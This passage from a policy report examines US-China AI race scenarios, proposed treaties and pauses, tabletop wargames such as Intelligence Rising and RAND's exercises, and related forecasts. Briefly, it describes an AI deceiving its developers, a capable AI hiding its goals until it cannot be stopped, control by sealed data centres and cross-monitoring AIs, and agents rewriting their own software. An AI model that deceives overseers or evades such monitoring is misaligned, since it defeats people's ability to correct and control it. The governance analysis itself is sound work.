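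The estimate of more than a decade therefore depends on slowing research as well as counting chips. This is awkward for Plan A, because a secret project could use everything that honest laboratories publish. Romeo Dean, a co-author, has accepted that slowing research would depend mostly on regulators and that publication alone would not be enough.

It is hard to see how scenarios would stop a race that has begun. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company publishing a paper on training data that makes its AI smoother to use and seemingly a little smarter, though standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has only 200 staff, some of whom are busy with a data centre that harms fish. By the time it has raised the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the method. The commenter doubts that regulation could slow research by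 more than half. In the calculation above, halving the pace would give a secret project between seven and eight years.

The commenter would rather destroy chips, chip factories and chipmaking machines, since governments are better at controlling objects than ideas. Rebuilding the industry might take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to repair a broken agreement. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that this could be at least as good as Plan A, but that it would make a secret project more dangerous. 100,000 hidden chips could be decisive in a world that had given up advanced computing, but they give their owner little extra power in Plan A because everyone has strong AI.

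### Signing in order to slow the other side

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China could gain from signing the agreement and running a secret project even if the project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States. If so, the estimate of less than 10 percent would understate how likely China is to try.

Kokotajlo argues that this kind of cheating would gain little, because a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones, which would have nearly all the world's computing power and would still be advancing. China would have to put almost all its own chips under American inspection to get the delay. If inspectors found the secret project, China would also risk losing an agreement that had given it a tie.

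This answers the fear that China would overtake the United States in secret, but it does not fully meet the objection. The authors themselves say that China would sign partly because it is behind and would benefit from slowing the United States. An American official who values the lead above everything else would therefore have reason to refuse even if China were certain to comply. Kokotajlo would have to persuade that official that the lead is less valuable than it looks, which inspections cannot show.

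Another commenter on the announcement argued that fear of AI, however strong, would not stop either side from cheating. Suppose the two countries set the ceiling where the total harm to both from going slightly higher would equal the total benefit. A country that went slightly higher alone would get all the benefit but suffer only part of the harm, so it would gain. If both became more afraid, they would agree on a lower ceiling, but each would still gain by exceeding it. The commenter concluded that whether an agreement holds depends on things like transparency and honour.

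That reasoning applies to small violations. In the earlier stag hunt between two countries, racing was all or nothing, and a country that raced alone made itself worse off. The two results are consistent if countries that would never break an agreement openly are still tempted to go slightly over the limit. Inspectors would then need to be good at detecting small violations, which are the hardest to tell from honest mistakes.

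### If the agreement breaks down

Computing power would keep growing during the agreement. Kokotajlo warns that if the agreement collapsed after some years, the countries could start racing again with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as before, so AI would improve even faster than if they had never stopped. Under the plan, each side would therefore be able to destroy the other's new data centres. The United States would build in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build in Canada, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Each might also hold a switch that disables the other's chips. The aim is to return both countries to where they were before the agreement, without attacks on either country's territory.

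In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Canada and Mongolia would have their own views. He also thinks that exposed data centres could make a crisis worse. A country with nuclear submarines can wait out a false alarm, because enough of them would survive an attack to retaliate. A country whose data centres could be destroyed within minutes might feel it had to use them or strike first.

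How serious this is depends on how many chips the two countries have hidden. If they have hidden very few, a country that strikes first can expect to lose its own data centres in return and end up no better off. If it has a large secret stock of chips, it can destroy its rival's computing power and keep some of its own. The threat of destruction works only if inspectors have already found most of the chips, so it cannot replace inspection.

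### How likely do the authors think it is?

They put the chance of Plan A, or something close to it, at 5 to 20 percent. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. Together these figures imply a roughly 4 to 17 percent chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid total catastrophe. He compares the remaining risk to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", but thinks every alternative is worse.

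Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers a less demanding kind of agreement, counting any treaty that controls or monitors AI development. In August 2025 forecasters gave a 17 percent chance of one by 2030 and 36 percent by 2040. These estimates predate the accidents and talks of 2026 and include weak treaties, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 5 to 20 percent range for Plan A. They do suggest that the range is fairly optimistic for something so ambitious.

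A plan with a low chance of adoption can still be useful if parts of it work on their own. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks that inspection and openness would help a lot even if governments ignored the rest of the plan. Kokotajlo also suggests smaller steps, such as tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving only 20 percent for research.

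### A stricter halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, takes a harder line. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four of its researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) set out a draft agreement that would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. The draft has no plot, but its text and staged timetable serve as a normative scenario.

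The draft limits training by the total number of calculations:

- Above 10²⁴, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the work.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without asking.

DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many calculations to train as the upper limit allows, and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, took about five times as many. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting it too high could be disastrous. People could go on using safe AI that already existed.

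Better methods would weaken this limit, because each year developers could train a more capable model with the same 10²⁴ calculations. They would help a secret project in Plan A in the same way. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. MIRI would stop laboratories from making dangerous discoveries, whereas Plan A has them publish what they discover. It would enforce the ban partly by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers, because people can do much theoretical research without a data centre.

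The two proposals are closer on chips. Under MIRI's draft, police and intelligence agencies would find chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use and surprise inspections. Governments would gather the chips into monitored buildings, where inspectors would first determine whether they were being used to train new models or only to run old ones. The United States and China would lead an executive council, and each could make its own checks without relying on an international agency.

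Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore propose pressing other countries to join, by offering access to permitted AI to those that do and sanctioning those that don't. The coalition could also disrupt a project that refused to stop. Conflict would still be a danger under their draft, but the threat would be directed at whoever is still racing.

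The paper acknowledges that its proposed agreement would give up useful AI, cost investors money, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some opportunity for authoritarian rule. It says that political leaders are not willing to sign at present. It judges that the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it soon, but that new methods could make it less effective later.

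### How long would an agreement have to last?

A commenter on the announcement of Plan A asked why the scenario doesn't recommend a complete shutdown, which it includes as Plan S. The authors consider a shutdown a serious proposal but doubt that governments would maintain it for long enough.

The disagreement is partly about how likely an agreement is to collapse, which nobody knows. In a made-up example, an agreement with a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year would have about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 21 percent chance of lasting thirty. If the yearly chance were 1 percent, those figures would be 90 and 74 percent. Someone who believes the risk is closer to 5 percent has reason to use the time quickly, as Plan A does, while someone who believes it is closer to 1 percent can wait for a much better understanding of AI.

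Waiting might even make an agreement stronger. The commenter who wanted to destroy chip factories hopes that the United States and China could become as friendly over a century as France and Germany have since 1926. But France and Germany fought another world war during that time, and a pause on AI might not survive one.

The other disagreement is over what governments should do with the delay. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but thinks that huge numbers of expert-level AIs might do it in a few years. He would keep them in sealed data centres, have AIs from other companies and countries watch them, and let people read their reasoning. Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, expects people working with such AIs to reach wrong answers and continue anyway. He still thinks Plan A could help, because what researchers learned under it might persuade world leaders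 to shut everything down.

If Soares is right about alignment, Plan A stops the race between countries but still leads to disaster. If Kokotajlo is right, MIRI's halt gives up help that would have made a safe outcome possible. Better inspection would make either agreement last longer, but it can't resolve their disagreement about alignment.

### Stops that begin with an accident

Some scenarios rely on an accident rather than a master plan. In "The Corked Bottle", one of the eight futures by Pavel and colleagues, a serious accident halts AGI development. In "Diplomacy", one of the scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, an accident pushes governments to cooperate. Their cooperation lasts in one ending and breaks down in the other.

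An accident can change what governments believe much faster than an argument. In the earlier example of two countries deciding whether to race, a disaster that lowered both governments' estimates of the chance of controlling the AI from 0.9 to 0.7 would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If the estimates fell far enough below that, each government would hold back regardless of what the other did, and they would have little need for inspectors.

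The same example suggests how such a stop could end. After several quiet years, or after researchers announced a promising safety technique, officials might again put the chance of control at 0.9. Racing would then seem worthwhile again, even though nothing about the rival had changed. Unless the governments had built an inspection system while they were still afraid, neither could tell when the other had changed its mind.

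To stop a race, an accident also has to be bad enough to frighten two governments but small enough for them to survive. Kokotajlo cautions that the most dangerous failures might give no warning, because a capable AI could hide its real goals until nobody could stop it. The accidents of 2026 made some companies pause parts of their work, but they did not make either government limit AI development.

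Governments may also blame each other for an accident. In the second ending of Plateau, a wave of cyberattacks increases both fear and rivalry, and leading powers often ignore attacks on their rivals. After attackers break into thousands of American servers, the United States, the European Union and China hurriedly pass matching laws that ban releasing a model for anyone to download if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. But mostly Western countries attend the next AI summit, and hopes of wider cooperation fade. The three powers can agree on this rule because none of them gains much from criminals having the models, whereas they would give up far more by limiting their own most advanced AI.

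Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may act only in a crisis, and want a tested agreement ready before one comes. An accident could then make leaders willing to stop, and they would already have a way to check that everyone has stopped. To last, such a stop would need the checks shown in the table for the last two scenarios.

| Scenario | Trigger | Limit | Check | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
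| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | OpenBrain finds that its AI is deceiving it | OpenBrain returns to older models for some months | Researchers read the new models' reasoning, but people cannot check the later treaty | Safety work takes longer than the American lead allows |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Frightening incidents and an American offer to China | A shared ceiling on capability, with a pause at expert level | Chip tracking and mutual audits of data centres | Research advances too fast, or a government leaves |
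| MIRI's draft agreement | Leaders decide that the risk of extinction is unacceptable | No training above 10²⁴ calculations and a ban on dangerous research | Chip tracking, monitored buildings, interviews and whistleblowers | Leaders never agree, or can't keep up the halt for decades |
| The Corked Bottle | A serious accident | AGI development stops | Inspectors able to find hidden work | Fear fades before inspection is ready |
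| Diplomacy | An accident | Governments cooperate to restrain AI | Inspectors able to detect violations early | Cooperation unravels in one of the two endings |

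## What happens when people play the race out?

The writer of a scenario decides what every government in it does. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, for example, China accepts the American offer because the authors thought it would. A tabletop exercise is a role-playing game in which participants act for governments or companies as a scenario unfolds. The participants make the decisions and may want different things, so whoever plays China can reject the offer.

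In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) compares ways of exploring AI's future and considers workshops, scenarios and role-play perhaps the most promising. Among the other methods, novels have to entertain, and individual experts have a poor record of prediction. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) cite experiments in which people tried to predict decisions in real conflicts. Experts and novices both did badly when they only imagined themselves in the parties' positions. Groups that acted out the roles and dealt with each other came much closer to the real decisions.

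The experimenters could check those predictions against what had happened. Nobody can yet do this for a game about the arrival of superintelligence, so such a game is more like a scenario written by several people than a forecast.

### One turn of Intelligence Rising

Avin helped start the game Intelligence Rising in 2017 as a free-form exercise, and his group gave it fixed rules at a workshop in Oxford in 2019. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies, usually one from each country, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents two years.

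1. The teams negotiate. They can make promises, trade favours and lie.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions. These can be almost anything the players can describe, such as offering visas to AI researchers, blockading Taiwan or hacking a competitor.
3. Each team divides its research capacity among projects. The technologies form a tree in which earlier ones unlock later ones, and safety research uses the same capacity as everything else.
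4. Each team decides whether to keep any of this secret. All the teams commit themselves before they learn what the others have chosen.
5. A facilitator works out the results, with the help of dice and each team's scores for money and for soft, hard and cyber power, and then describes how the world has changed.

The top of the tree is what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. If several teams deploy it on the same turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system spoils the ending for everyone. Suppose each system has an 80 percent chance of being safe. The chance of a good ending is then 80 percent with one team, 64 percent with two and 51 percent with three. A second racer adds to the danger, as in the earlier example of two countries deciding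 whether to race.

After the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may test it by privately asking each team whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is harder if the teams have put a lot of effort into verification.

### Forty-three games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total. Five games, with 20 to 60 players each, were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI or work on its risks. The other 38 were for existing groups, usually of 8 to 12 people. These groups included university courses, student societies, think tanks, four groups from AI companies and two from insurance companies. In at least 10 games, most players already worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training to do so.

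After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and how strongly each of eleven themes, such as espionage and agreements between states, had featured. Facilitators completed the form for only 17 games, or 40 percent. They also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games.

The findings come mostly from the memories of three facilitators, Avin, Gruetzemacher and James Fox. Their co-author Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, gave each of them the forms from their own games as a reminder. Each facilitator then listed answers to three questions, including which storylines and behaviour kept recurring, and the three met to sort their answers into groups.

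This was a sensible way to organise what they remembered, but it didn't produce a count, and the paper reports that things happened "almost always", in "quite a few games" or in "a large minority". People also remember dramatic endings better than dull ones. The facilitators had been comparing notes for years, so their three matching memories are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be.

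### What the players did

When all research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. They poached researchers and favoured projects that would speed up later ones. They tended to neglect safety research until just before the end, or tried to get governments to pay for it. Yet they spent much of their negotiating time telling both governments how important safety was.

In most games, states supported a company by funding it, buying its services or partnering with it. In a large minority they competed directly, which often meant nationalising a company. Players for the Chinese government and the Chinese company typically sat at the same table and planned together, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams. American companies generally sided with the US government too, but they often wanted something in return, such as lighter regulation, and were more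 likely to break their commitments in secret.

Theft was one of the most common events. A team that had led throughout could discover near the end that a rival had copied its work. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, as Katzke and Futerman expect of real states. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to take control of its chip factories, which slowed the Western companies but did not stop them. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons.

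Races often ended in last-minute talks between the two governments. These talks usually failed to produce terms both could accept, and when teams did sign a hurried agreement, one of them often broke it. Only a few games led to an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and in those games at least one team with substantial research capacity usually cheated.

The most worrying result is that no team ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

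Good endings almost always required coordination. Players had the best chance when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and signed treaties with thorough verification. Some groups also paused before anyone reached the top of the technology tree, which left time to test whether the AI was safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say pausing often prevented a catastrophe but was "perhaps less realistic". Even after a successful treaty, the ending usually depended on a dice roll.

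Pausing was probably easier in the middle of a game because no team was close to winning yet. By the end, a team had spent hours working towards its final technology, and its rivals could see how close it was.

Running the games also made the facilitators much more worried that the losing side in a real race would start a war, because it might see the winner's AI as a threat to its existence. They now think the two governments would need to agree to leave each other's political systems alone, whoever finishes first. Like Tan's proposal to share the prize, this would give the loser less reason to attack. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has found a reliable way to hold the winner to its promise, and Tan's proposal has the same weakness.

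### How much of the race was in the rules?

Much of what Intelligence Rising shows is built into its design. Its designers say it deals with conditions resembling a race, and they describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, so that one team's gain tends to be another's loss. They also made progress certain, with a technology tree that leads to radically transformative AI. They deliberately set a faster pace than they expected in reality, though they later found it surprisingly accurate.

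Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. Avin and colleagues explain that an earlier version gave teams a limited supply of talented researchers partly to create "adversarial tension", which they hoped would make players more creative. They also list conflict between decision-makers among the conditions that make role-play suitable, so people who choose the method because they expect conflict are likely to see some.

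The facilitators' rulings also influenced the results. When the American government tried to nationalise a company, they made it pass extra tests to represent opposition in Congress or a challenge in court. The study reports that China usually coordinated better, largely because its companies were easier to nationalise. That may well be true of the real countries, but the games can't confirm it, because the facilitators had made nationalisation harder for the Americans.

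The choice of teams probably mattered too. In early free-form games, teams with no advanced AI and no power to regulate it rarely changed the outcome, so the designers focused on the two governments and the companies. This kept the game simple, but it left no separate team to mediate or to form a coalition against both sides, as smaller countries sometimes do in real negotiations.

The players' backgrounds could have skewed the results in either direction. People who worry about AI might be more careful than real executives, which would make their failure to delay deployment especially alarming. But players were supposed to act as they thought real leaders would, so someone who has read for years about reckless companies may play one recklessly. The outcome would then reflect what that player already believed.

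Another possible cause of the broken agreements and sudden attacks in the closing minutes is that players can usually tell when a game is nearly over, since games last four or five hours on average. In the repeated games described earlier, promises lose their force when both sides know which round is the last. Players also never have to live with the outcome. Real governments would, but they might act the same way if they believed that superintelligence would end the contest just as completely.

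Some results owe less to the rules. Nobody told the Chinese teams to act as one or stopped any team from waiting before it deployed its AI. These results are better evidence of how people think, though still only of how these players thought when nothing real was at stake. Together, the 43 games show how a race tends to develop once a game has set one up, but they can't show that a race has to begin.

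### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND's exercises put all the players on the same side. According to RAND's report on its Robot Insurgency scenario, participants act as members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. The group works out what a crisis means for the country, considers options that its staff have prepared and recommends a response.

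Each exercise takes about two hours. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine different scenarios in about a year. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders played for a total of more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to roughly 13 people per run.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, participants learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

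Participants first had to decide how much of this to believe. A Chinese plan to reach AGI in a year is alarming only if it could work, and an American company that wants government help has a reason to exaggerate. They also discussed what was holding American companies back. Many favoured more investment and looser energy regulations, and some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified government data.

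The participants then disagreed about China. Those who thought falling behind was a greater danger than AI itself wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Participants who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures.

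Predd and colleagues report that participants stressed the government's need to understand frontier AI at home and abroad, and to have a framework for working with the companies that build it. Participants also wanted officials to be able to judge quickly whether an AGI would give its owner a lasting advantage. Girven adds that the government must be able to act at short notice. These recommendations would be useful whether the United States decided to race or to negotiate.

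Two Moonshots provides little evidence about whether a race would begin, because the exercise opens with China already racing. American officials misjudged whether Germany was racing in 1942, but participants in the exercise did not have to make that judgment about China. Nobody played the Chinese government, so participants who wanted an understanding with Beijing could not find out whether it would agree.

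The exercise is more informative about the prize and control premises. Participants all received the same news of a Chinese crash programme, but they recommended opposite policies depending on what they thought AGI would do for its owner and how dangerous they thought it was. The Chinese programme therefore didn't determine the American response, at least in this simulated committee.

RAND also runs exercises about other kinds of crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. A government that rehearsed only for a Chinese AI moonshot might come to see every AI crisis as part of a race.

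### The missing experiment

The wargaming researcher Elizabeth Bartels distinguishes four types of game that can inform policy, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise:

- System exploration games bring out how experts think a problem works and how it might develop.
- Alternative conditions games compare the decisions that people make in different circumstances.
- Innovation games look for new options.
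- Evaluation games judge what players do against a standard.

Intelligence Rising was designed mainly for teaching. As evidence, it and Two Moonshots come closest to system exploration, because both reveal what participants believe about a race. Neither deliberately changes one of the five premises while keeping everything else the same.

| Premise | Intelligence Rising | Two Moonshots |
|---|---|---|
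| Prize | Built into the teams' victory conditions | Players argue about it |
| Rival | Fixed, with rival teams in every game | Fixed by the Chinese programme |
| Control | A dice roll decides | Players argue about it |
| Verification | Depends on how much effort players put into it | No agreement exists to verify |
| Progress | Certain and fast | Players judge what China and the company claim |

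A game run under alternative conditions could test whether reliable verification prevents a race. Organisers would randomly assign groups to two versions with the same roles, briefing and number of turns. In one version, they would tell every team at the start that inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching a secret project within a turn. In the other, the chance would be 10 percent. Observers who did not know which version they were watching would record whether the two governments agreed to slow down and whether either then tried to cheat.

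Researchers would have to record what the teams chose before the facilitator announced the outcome. Players decide whether to try to cheat, but the rules determine whether they succeed, so researchers would learn nothing new from the success rate.

The existing games can't be used to tell whether stronger verification makes treaties last longer, even though some treaties in them had stronger checks than others. Players in Intelligence Rising decide how much effort to put into verification, and players who put in a lot probably trusted each other more to begin with. If their treaties lasted longer, either the inspections or the trust could be the reason. Assigning the inspections at random would separate the two effects.

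The experiment would need many games. Suppose agreements held in 20 percent of games with weak inspection and 50 percent with strong inspection. The organisers would need about 40 games of each version, or 80 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even that large a difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. That total is nearly twice the number of games the Intelligence Rising study covered, and would require around 800 players if each group had ten. It is still feasible, since RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of its simulations.

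The same design would work for the other premises. To test the premise about the prize, organisers could tell half the groups that no AI will be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent, which is what Fearon expects. To test the premise about the rival, they could give half the American teams reliable intelligence that China is not trying to build superintelligence. If those teams hurried anyway, as the Manhattan Project did after the German threat had faded, better information about a rival would be a weaker remedy than it seems.

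In 2023 the designers of Intelligence Rising added a "policy tree", based on newer research into how governments could regulate frontier AI, and they left games with this feature out of their study. Comparing those games with the 43 in the study might already show whether players cooperate more when they have better policies to choose from. The comparison would be rough, because players in later years also knew more about AI.

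Two exercises run by the AI Futures Project come closer to changing a single condition, although this report's only source for their results is one participant's informal notes. In each, one government was competent and very afraid of losing control of AI. When it was the American government, it led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing the United States to support it. When it was the Chinese government, the AI systems won easily. China had less computing power and less influence abroad, so it had little to offer an American government and a leading company that didn't share its fears.

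Two games are far too few to show that the country made the difference, especially since the second began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to bargain. But the contrast is a useful warning about Plan A, in which the frightened government also has the most chips. Further games could vary which side makes the first offer.

The results of such an experiment could be no better than its players' understanding of the people they represent. Of the 35 Intelligence Rising games held in person, 34 were in Europe or the United States and one was in Singapore. Their players generally portrayed China as taking AI safety at least as seriously as the United States. The facilitators noticed that most players were more comfortable in Western roles, but could not tell whether players portrayed those roles any more accurately. Running the same game with Chinese officials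 or researchers would at least show whether they portray Beijing the same way.

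## How do governance analysts and forecasters use these scenarios?

Governance analysts often test a single policy against several futures, while players in a tabletop exercise deal with one future for a few hours. Forecasters use scenarios to find events that they can put a date and a probability on.

### Testing a policy in several futures

Ideally, a policy would work in every future, but Convergence Analysis thinks it is more likely to work in some and fail in others. Analysts can either look for a policy that does tolerably well in most futures or try to work out which futures are more likely.

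Hua and Belfield, whose study Convergence Analysis reviews, asked whether the European Union could still enforce its competition law as AI develops. They considered five uncertainties, such as the speed of progress and the number of leading developers, which combine into 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 futures. That was too many to judge, so they mostly tested the law against one uncertainty at a time. This can miss problems that arise only when certain conditions occur together. For example, a law against price-fixing might also stop companies from agreeing to slow AI development, which matters most if AI is both advancing quickly and hard to control.

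The Centre for Future Generations has only five scenarios, so analysts can test a policy in all of them. The table tests three policies that the American government could adopt: a crash programme to build superintelligence first, tighter controls on chip exports, and a rule that owners of large computing clusters must report them. The judgements are original to this comparison, not the Centre's.

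| Future | Crash programme | Tighter chip controls | Reporting of large clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Bad: expensive, with little to win | Poor: lost sales for little gain | Harmless: cheap, but little to find |
| Big AI | Bad: could frighten a calm Beijing into racing | Good: helps preserve a lead of more than a year | Good: shows how much computing power a few companies hold |
| Diplomacy | Bad: would probably end the cooperation | Mixed: damages trust, unless Washington offers to lift them | Very good: inspectors need a list to start from |
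| Arms Race | Good: avoids falling behind, at a cost in safety | Mixed: slows China, but gives it more reason for sabotage | Good: shows which sites need protection from theft |
| Take-off | Mixed: might restrain the leading company or speed it up | Poor: takes years to work | Good, if the rule is already in force |

Reporting does best, partly because its direct effects are so limited. A list of clusters doesn't slow anyone down, but a government would need one to inspect the clusters, protect them or shut them down. A government that wanted to race could also use the list to find out whose chips to take over.

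Export controls are harder to judge. The Big AI scenario depends on them, yet the Centre for Future Generations also says that American controls have intensified technological competition. In "The Pause Perdures", a scenario from a 2023 workshop that Metaculus ran with the Future of Life Institute, the controls leave China at least five years behind, and Beijing accepts a limit on training in return for access to chips. The controls lead to a treaty because they work extremely well and Washington is willing to relax them. Washington has much less to offer when China is only months behind, as it was in 2026.

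### A policy can suit a race and help to start one

The crash programme is clearly a good choice only in the Arms Race scenario, but launching it would make that scenario more likely. The Centre defines a state race as one with big projects on both sides, and an American programme would give Beijing a reason to start its own.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a race has a 30 percent chance of starting if the United States launches no programme. In a race, the United States loses 40 without a programme and 20 with one. If no race starts, a programme wastes 5. The expected loss is 0.3 × 40 = 12 without a programme and 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 with one, so the programme looks worthwhile.

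If the programme itself raises the chance of a race to 60 percent, the expected loss with the programme becomes 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14, and the United States would do better without it. With these losses, the same is true whenever the programme raises the chance of a race above about 47 percent.

Officials who think a race is inevitable put its chance at 100 percent whatever they do. They calculate that the programme always cuts the loss from 40 to 20, because it can't start a race that is coming anyway. This leaves out the risk that the programme itself starts a race, which would decide whether to go ahead if they were wrong about inevitability.

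Even a policy meant to slow AI down can have this side effect. Participants in the 2023 workshop thought that American limits on computing power would raise the chance of having more than ten frontier developers in 2030 from 51 to 68 percent, because the leading laboratories could no longer pull ahead. More developers could make the race fiercer, but the participants who studied this question thought the benefit of slower progress would outweigh that risk.

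### Who received the scenarios, and did anything change?

The British government produced its scenarios for its own departments. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, also has scenarios for governing AI. The Centre for Future Generations cites an October 2024 meeting of the OECD's Global Strategy Group as their source. At the group's meetings, senior officials from member countries discuss long-term trends.

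In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a scenario workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, match each of the workshop's five futures with a response:

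| Future in 2030 | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| AI barely improves | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Advanced AI that users mostly control | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Two or more superintelligences under control | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of war |
| One superintelligence under control | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
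| Superintelligence that nobody controls | Cooperate internationally to prevent it |

The table doesn't show how each response would do in the other four futures, so it isn't a full stress test. Promoting adoption is sensible if AI stalls, but it could make a country more dependent on a system that is about to escape control. Cooperation looks like a safe choice because it appears in all three futures with superintelligence, but Canada can't make Washington and Beijing cooperate. Cass-Beggs and da Mota therefore advise other governments to lay the foundations of an agreement that the leading AI powers could join later.

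The Centre for Future Generations writes mainly for European policymakers and does not name any government that commissioned its scenarios. It points out that the EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass while the technology kept changing. It wants governments to hire more technical experts, revise policies faster and pair scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections.

No decision can so far be traced to any of these four sets of scenarios. They may still have had an effect, since officials rarely name the document that changed their minds. The Ottawa workshop also followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Wack estimated how many of Shell's decision centres had acted on his scenarios, but nobody has published a similar estimate for AI scenarios.

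American exercises have influential audiences too. The AI Futures Project lists congressional staffers, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its past players. RAND runs its games on its own initiative and pays for them with gifts and operating income. The large number of these games is evidence that officials and executives are willing to attend, but not that a government asked for the results or used them.

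### Turning a story into questions

An analyst who finds that a policy works in some futures and fails in others needs to know which futures are more likely. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A better crystal ball*, propose combining scenarios with forecasts. Planners first write scenarios that cover a wide range of long-term futures. They then ask what would happen early on if the world were heading towards each one, and turn those events into questions with deadlines. Forecasters can answer these questions within months or a few years, and planners can use the answers to see which scenario is becoming more likely.

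The 2023 workshop by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute used a similar method over two days.

1. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed mainly in how suddenly AI advanced and how far companies and countries cooperated.
2. Experts listed developments that would push the world towards each scenario and ranked them.
3. The organisers and experts picked policies that might affect the twenty or so most important developments.
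4. Teams of experts and experienced forecasters estimated how likely a policy was if a certain event happened, and how likely a dangerous development was if a government adopted a certain policy.

The teams gave a 30 percent chance that the United States would limit computing power for training by 2025 if a "moderate" AI catastrophe came first, and 10 percent otherwise. This supports the scenarios in which an accident brings about restraint. But a disaster counted as a moderate catastrophe if it led even one senior official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. Participants gave an 80 percent chance that such a catastrophe would happen by 2030.

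The forecasters also considered rules on how programs may call an AI model, which might stop AI agents from rewriting their own software to improve themselves. They put the chance of such self-improvement at 90 percent without the rules and 67 percent with them. They gave the rules only a 7 percent chance of passing by 2027, so a campaign that raised it to 17 percent would have reduced the overall chance of self-improvement by about 2 percentage points (0.1 × 23). Analysts can use such calculations to compare campaigns, although each question had only five or six forecasters on average, and Metaculus warns against treating the answers as authoritative.

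Forecasters can't score a conditional forecast if its condition is never met. In one Metaculus question, 12 people estimated when AI would be able to develop AI software. Their estimate was July 2028 if the United States restricted computing power before 2026, and April 2027 if it didn't. The United States didn't impose restrictions in time, so Metaculus annulled the first half of the question, and nobody will learn whether restrictions would have delayed this ability by fifteen months. The historical claims about the hydrogen bomb can't be tested for the same reason.

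The fifteen-month gap is also not necessarily the effect of the policy, because the forecast compares two worlds that may differ in many other ways. For example, a country might restrict computing power after a serious accident, and the accident itself could slow AI down by frightening investors.

### How likely do forecasters think an agreement or a pause is?

Metaculus asked whether the US and China would reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029. On 4 June 2026, 144 forecasters put the chance at 9 percent. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington three months later, so the figure may be out of date.

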